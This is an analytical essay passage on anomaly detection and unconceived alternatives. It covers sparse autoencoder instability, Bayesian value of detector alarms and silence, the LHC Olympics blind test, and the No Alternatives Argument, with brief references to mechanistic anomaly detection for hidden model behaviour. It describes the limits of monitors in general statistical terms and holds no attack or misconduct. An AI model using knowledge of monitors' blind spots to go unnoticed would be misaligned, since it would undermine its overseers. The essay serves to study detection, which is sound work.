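The researchers also adapted the measurement to the failure they were looking for. To detect unfamiliar kinds of picture, they tracked the probabilities the model gave to all possible answers, not just its original answer, because they expected the model to be less certain about unfamiliar pictures. That expectation is reasonable and a good example of premise 4 in its stronger sense. With the change, the method was competitive with existing detectors but did not beat the best of them when the pictures were only slightly unfamiliar.

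### Whether a model has one right set of features

These methods would depend less on a designer if each model had one correct set of internal features to discover. The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable in the text, and some hoped that these were the features the model itself uses.

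Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder, but they found the problem in three language models. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

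The number of features matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller sets were incomplete. They also found that many features of a large autoencoder break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so those features aren't basic units. They suggest looking for other methods or choosing a size that suits the task.

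More encouragingly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. But together they can cover the same few directions among the activations in every run, so they are not just noise, although each run divides those directions differently.

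If this holds generally, a detector could avoid some of the arbitrariness by measuring activity in those shared directions as a whole instead of counting individual features, which would make it more sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Rare features may also matter more to a detector than to someone summarising the model's usual behaviour, since a rare failure may activate only those features.

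In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, learned features gave no advantage over raw activations. The researchers counted the sparse autoencoder features that became active on a test case but had never been active on a trusted one. On Llama this scored 73.7%, compared with 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the original model, not the version with two characters, which may have put the learned features at a disadvantage.

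Christiano's procedure might need something other than better features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods of this kind identify which features are active, not the mechanisms in the network's weights that produce them. It argues that mechanistic anomaly detection first requires a reliable way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, though researchers may not need to understand what each one does.

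Until they have one, choosing the size of the list will partly decide what counts as rare. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature responsible for 70% of the X-ray model's correct reports of pneumonia, and a larger one splits that feature into 700 equally common variants, each responsible for 0.1%. If the engineer treats features as reasons and keeps ε at 0.002, none of those reports is suspect under the first autoencoder, but all of them are under the second.

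## What an alarm and a silence show, and whether the remaining assumption can be tested

Whatever features, score and baseline the engineer chose, the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent for each image. The strong relocation claim is that moving the assumption about failures into the detector gains nothing. One way to test this is to work out how much each result should change her mind, and how far that depends on a number she doesn't know.

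### What silence is worth

Let π be the probability of a failure before the detector runs, α the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate. By Bayes' theorem,

P(failure | silence) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

P(failure | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)α]

With a prior of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the results are:

| Detection rate | Probability of failure after silence | Probability of failure after an alarm |
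| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0% | 5.05% | 0% |

At a detection rate of 90%, silence makes a failure about ten times less probable. At 1%, silence has no effect, because the detector then flags faulty and normal images equally often. If the detector scores a failure as more normal than the normal cases, as density models did with house numbers, silence makes that failure slightly more probable.

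For "something else", d is an average over all the failures that nobody has listed, weighted by how probable each one is. That makes d the catch-all's likelihood when the evidence is an alarm, and Salmon's reason for thinking that nobody can calculate that likelihood still applies.

Whatever d is, the probability of failure after silence lies between zero and 5.05%, so at worst the risk is about the same as before. The danger is that the engineer measures a detection rate of 90% on familiar failures, applies it to unfamiliar ones, and believes the risk has fallen to 0.5% when it is still 5%.

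More silence also helps less than one might expect. Suppose the engineer is worried about a fault in the model itself, which would affect every image. Half of the unlisted faults leave a trace that the detector catches 90% of the time, and the other half leave none. One silent image lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 2.8%. A second lowers it to 2.6%, and there it stays however many follow. By then she has practically ruled out the faults that leave a trace, and silence is just as probable with one of the others as with no fault at all. If r is the share of faults that leave a trace, the probability can never fall below

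π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

### What an alarm is worth

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on the detection rate, but an alarm can be useful even when that rate is low. At a detection rate of 10%, an alarm raises the probability of failure from 5% to 34%, while silence barely changes it. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by d/α, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so it is informative whenever the detector flags failures several times as often as normal cases. Silence is informative only if the detector catches most failures.

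The engineer can also follow up an alarm. Suppose she runs this weak detector on 10,000 images, of which 500 are faulty. It flags 50 of the faulty images and 95 normal ones. If she examines all 145 and recognises the faults when she sees them, she finds 50 failures without needing to know d.

The other 450 faulty images are among 9,855 silent ones, and nothing indicates which to examine. She could still examine a random sample. In 300 silent images she would expect to find about 14 faults, and from that she could estimate that about 450 remain and that the detection rate is roughly 10%. This is her most direct check on d. It takes a great deal of work if failures are rare. If one silent image in 10,000 is faulty, she would have to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one faulty image. She would also miss any fault that she wouldn't recognise.

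### Listing explanations and defending a detector

The strong claim holds only if a detector's assumption is no easier to state, check or get right than the likelihood of the catch-all. The table compares what each approach requires of the person who relies on it.

| | Listing rival explanations | Defending a detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What one has to state | Every serious rival and what it predicts | The features, score and baseline, and the claim that failures leave a trace in them |
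| What one can check | Whether each named rival fits the evidence | The false-alarm rate, the detection rate for planted failures, and the cause of each alarm |
| What a newly discovered failure adds | One more rival for the list | One more test of whether failures leave a trace |

It can be hard to say what a rival hypothesis predicts, even when the hypothesis is well known. Rowbottom points out that more than a hundred years after Newton, it was still unclear how much his mechanics could predict, because physicists had not yet thought of many of the models that connect the theory to real systems. Someone who defends a detector has to make one broad claim about all possible failures, rather than work out what each one predicts.

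The last row matters most for unconceived failures. Suppose the engineer learns that her model has been reading a hospital's name printed in the corner of the image. She can add this to her list, which protects her against that fault and perhaps a few similar ones. She can also run last year's detector on the affected images to see whether it would have flagged them. If she does this for 20 such surprises and the detector flags all of them, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of failures of the kind that surprise her.

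These surprises have to be discovered independently of the detector, for example through patients' later diagnoses. Otherwise the detector would have a perfect record by construction. The record also favours failures that leave a trace in something people already measure, since people tend to discover those. But it is evidence about failures that nobody had listed at the time, and a list of explanations provides no equivalent evidence.

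### Planted failures and overlapping detectors

Advocates of anomaly detection can test a detector without waiting for unexpected failures. They can plant 200 faults in a system, count how many the detector catches, and have a detection rate within a week. Critics answer that somebody had to think of every planted fault, so the test covers only failures people have already imagined.

Planting failures can at least show how much the detection rate varies between kinds of failure the designer didn't have in mind. If a detector catches between 85% and 95% of each of 30 very different kinds, it would be odd if it caught only 5% of the next kind. If the results range from chance to perfect, as they did across the tasks on which Johnston and colleagues tested their detectors, the average is a poor guide to the detection rate for a new kind of failure.

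Advocates can also run several detectors with different features and compare what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. Suppose one detector finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The first has found 80% of the second's faults. If it has found the same share of all faults, there are 50 in total. Together the detectors have found 46, so four remain undetected.

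This calculation assumes that faults missed by one detector are no harder for the second to find than any other faults. If another 50 faults left no trace in either set of features, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be four.

Detectors can share a blind spot even when their designers try to make them different. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) compares five detectors used to search for new particles in real collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. One detector uses the momenta of up to 100 particles in each jet, a narrow spray of particles. Three use four to seven quantities computed from the jets, such as their mass. The fifth also uses simulations of possible new particles, to make it less likely to react to defects in the measuring equipment.

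All five look for a heavy particle that decays into exactly two jets, and for a narrow peak in the combined mass of those jets. This restriction was reasonable because it let the physicists estimate the background from neighbouring masses. But all five would miss a particle that decayed without producing jets, and comparing their results would not reveal this. The CMS Collaboration also tried its methods on top quarks in real data and identified jets consistent with them. That is a more realistic test than a simulation, although physicists have known about top quarks since 1995.

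### A blind test in particle physics

A better test separates the people who plant the anomalies from the people who build the detectors. Particle physicists organised one in 2020, and *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Entrants received three sets of simulated collisions, called black boxes, and had to say whether each contained a new particle and, if so, what its properties were. They could practise on data with a known particle, which had a mass of 3.5 TeV (roughly 3,700 times that of a proton) and broke up into two lighter particles, each producing a jet.

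The organisers gave the test two of the difficulties of a real search. They changed the simulation settings between the practice data and the boxes, so entrants could not assume that normal collisions would look the same in both. They also hid so few collisions from the new particle in Box 1 that a simple count would show no significant excess.

| Box | What the organisers had hidden | What the blind entries reported |
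| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 834 collisions, out of a million, from a particle of the practice type with a mass of 3.82 TeV | Four of nine found the mass |
| 2 | Nothing | Four of five reported a particle |
| 3 | 3,200 collisions from a 4.2 TeV particle that decays in two ways | Four of five reported a particle, but none found the real one |

Box 1 is a real success. Three of the four successful entries came within 0.2 TeV of the true mass, and the fourth was right within its stated margin of error. An entry that just repeated the practice particle's mass of 3.5 TeV would have missed by 0.32 TeV. But only one of the nine entries also got the particle's other properties right. One of the four successful entries was an ordinary classifier trained on the practice particle, and its author thinks it may never have picked up the real signal.

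Of the other two boxes, Box 3 contained a particle and Box 2 didn't, but four of the five entries for each box reported one. On those figures d/α is 1, so the report alone should not have changed anyone's mind about whether there was a particle. Five entries are too few to estimate either rate well. A physicist with a real alarm could also look for the same particle in new data, where a chance cluster would be unlikely to recur. Even so, Kasieczka and colleagues wonder whether other physicists would believe such an alarm, because for decades an existing theory has precisely predicted every new fundamental particle before its discovery.

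Box 3 contained nearly four times as many signal collisions as Box 1, so a shortage of signal doesn't explain why everyone missed it. The particle sometimes produced two jets and sometimes three, and the organisers had chosen the numbers so that finding only one of these patterns would not give a significant result. The jets' internal structure was also less informative than in the practice data. One team attributes its failure to its detector, which responded to structure within a large jet and so was insensitive to this signal.

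That team's features had helped with Box 1, although the team reported that result only after the answer was public. The team had to choose an order for listing the particles in a jet, and picked one that makes a jet with two or more separate cores easy to recognise. The choice significantly improved performance, and the team calls this stage of the work hugely influential. Premise 4 is true in its stronger sense here, because the designers had a kind of anomaly in mind and chose the features to suit it.

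Every method that found an anomaly in the Olympics first reduced the full list of particle momenta to fewer quantities, guided by ideas about what new particles might look like. This clearly illustrates the critics' argument.

Another team's experiments on practice particles give the advocates some support, though. It built a detector around rough guesses about new particles, and found that a guess of jets with two cores helped the detector find a particle whose jets had three. An ordinary classifier trained on the two-core guess did very badly on the same particle. A wrong hypothesis can therefore be useful in the design of a detector when it would fail as an entry on a list. (The detector still reported a nonexistent particle in Box 2 and missed the real one in Box 3.)

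The Box 3 particle in the Olympics was a surprise to the entrants, but the organisers took it from published theory, so somebody had already conceived of it. A failure that nobody has conceived of could be easier or harder to detect than this one. Organisers cannot test which, because they cannot deliberately plant a failure that nobody has thought of.

### More features, and searches that find nothing

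Physicists have since tried to depend less on a designer's guess. Das, Hein and colleagues (2026) write in *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection* that such a search's independence from particular theories is "strongly tied to the choice of input features". They compared a standard set of four features with much larger sets, including one that combines several families of physical quantities and has up to about a thousand features. They tested each set on six kinds of simulated particle, and created four of these because earlier studies had relied on very few kinds.

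The largest set was the most sensitive across this range of particles. On average, it could support a discovery with about 2.5 times less signal than the standard set needed. Irrelevant features generally make anomalies harder to find, but this detector, like Scott and Blanchard's method, compares a mixed sample with a clean one and so learns from the data which features differ. The designer therefore has less to choose if the signal is large enough.

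Das and colleagues also measure regret, which they calculate for each particle by dividing the amount of signal a feature set needs by the amount the best tested set needs. A regret of 1 means that no other tested set did better, and a regret of 3 means that the choice of features tripled the signal required. They report the average and the worst regret over all the particles, which makes the problem the critics raise measurable.

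The result covers only the particles and feature sets in the comparison. All six particles have a mass of 3.5 TeV and decay into two jets, and the researchers centred the search on that mass for simplicity. A feature set could have a regret of 1 for all six and still be useless for detecting a particle that decays differently.

When a general search finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret than when a search aimed at a specific theory finds nothing. If physicists look for one particular particle and don't find it, they can calculate the highest rate at which it could occur and still go unnoticed. This gives a list of explanations an advantage, because each failed search rules out something definite. A general search is sensitive to many possible particles at once, and Kasieczka and colleagues say it is challenging to define which ones.

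One suggestion is to choose a few representative particles, add their signals to the data and check whether the search would have found them. Because many of these detectors learn from the data they search, this means retraining the detector for each type and amount of signal. One early search of this kind, by the ATLAS experiment, needed tens of thousands of neural networks to produce its final limits. The result is a set of detection rates for particles that someone has already thought of.

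### What a record of failed searches can show

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) works out when failed searches justify concluding that there is little left to find. It considers scientists who have a theory and have tried hard for a long time to find another that satisfies the same constraints and fits the same data. The theory doesn't predict that they will fail, but their failure is evidence that few alternatives exist. If few exist, the theory is more likely to agree with all past and future observations.

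The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. The failed search affects confidence in the theory only through the number of alternatives.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of that number.
3. A search is no more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger one makes both a failed search and the theory less likely.

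Under these assumptions, a failed search always raises the probability of the theory, even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need the second assumption.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger cite the Higgs boson as a success of this kind of reasoning. Physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that it existed, because they could find no alternative to the Higgs model, and experiments at CERN eventually confirmed it. But such reasoning has also failed. Most nineteenth-century physicists saw no alternative to a material medium that carries light waves, and no such medium exists.

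The theorem proves that a failed search for rivals supports a theory, but not how strongly. Suppose the engineer's account is that the model learned the signs of pneumonia, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that this account has no serious rival. She gives the account a probability of 90% if it has no serious rival and 30% if it has several. Her colleagues then search for a rival, and are certain to find none if none exists. If there are several, the search fails 10% of the time when they are easy to find and 90% of the time when they are hard to find. She considers it equally likely that they are easy or hard to find.

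When the search fails, the engineer's confidence in the account rises from 60% to 70%. Her confidence that any rivals would be hard to find rises from 50% to 63%, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support "this problem is too complicated for us" more strongly than it supports the theory. If the engineer was already 95% sure that rivals would be hard to find, her confidence in the account rises only from 60% to 62%.

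Menon (2018) argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support, such as these small increases. Dawid replies that the prior probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful field of research. They could both be right, since those priors may be reasonable in favourable cases even if the theorem does not guarantee significant support.

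The disagreement is about the same unknown as before. In the example, if there was a rival, the colleagues would find it half the time on average. That figure is their detection rate, and their failure to find a rival corresponds to a detector's silence.

Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from a track record. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may hold for the new theory. They admit that this part of their account is informal. The engineer could use this method if her company had trained a dozen similar models and years of use had shown that most followed the intended rule, but not for the first model of a new kind.

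A different objection, from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, is that Dawid and colleagues assume a link between a theory's probability and the number of its alternatives without establishing it. His counterexample has ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.1, and a background hypothesis that is true if one of the first five is. When evidence rules out the first hypothesis, the other nine should rise to 0.111 each. But the background hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and he argues that this should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply it, lowering each to 0.099. Those four would then be less probable than at the start, despite having fewer rivals.

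The counterexample fails because it counts the same information twice. The background hypothesis fell only because the first hypothesis was false, and the figure of 0.111 already accounts for that. (His final probabilities also add up to about 1.01.) But he is right that the number of rivals is a crude measure. One rival more plausible than the theory weakens it more than ten far-fetched ones do, and one common fault can harm more patients than ten rare ones.

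Dawid and colleagues also prove a result that helps show what a record of silence could bound. Someone can be nearly certain that a theory has few alternatives and still expect infinitely many on average, if they give very large numbers enough probability. A search that finds no alternatives can make this average finite if the chance of finding none falls fast enough as the number of alternatives grows, for example in proportion to one over that number. That condition is reasonable when each extra alternative gives the searchers another chance of finding one, but not for failures that leave no trace, since a thousand of them are no more likely to raise an alarm than one.

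If five detectors that all measure brightness and sharpness raise no alarm, the engineer therefore learns very little about whether her model recognises a hospital's scanner. She would learn more by taking X-rays of the same patients on two hospitals' scanners and comparing the model's outputs, but she would probably do this only if the scanner was already on her list.
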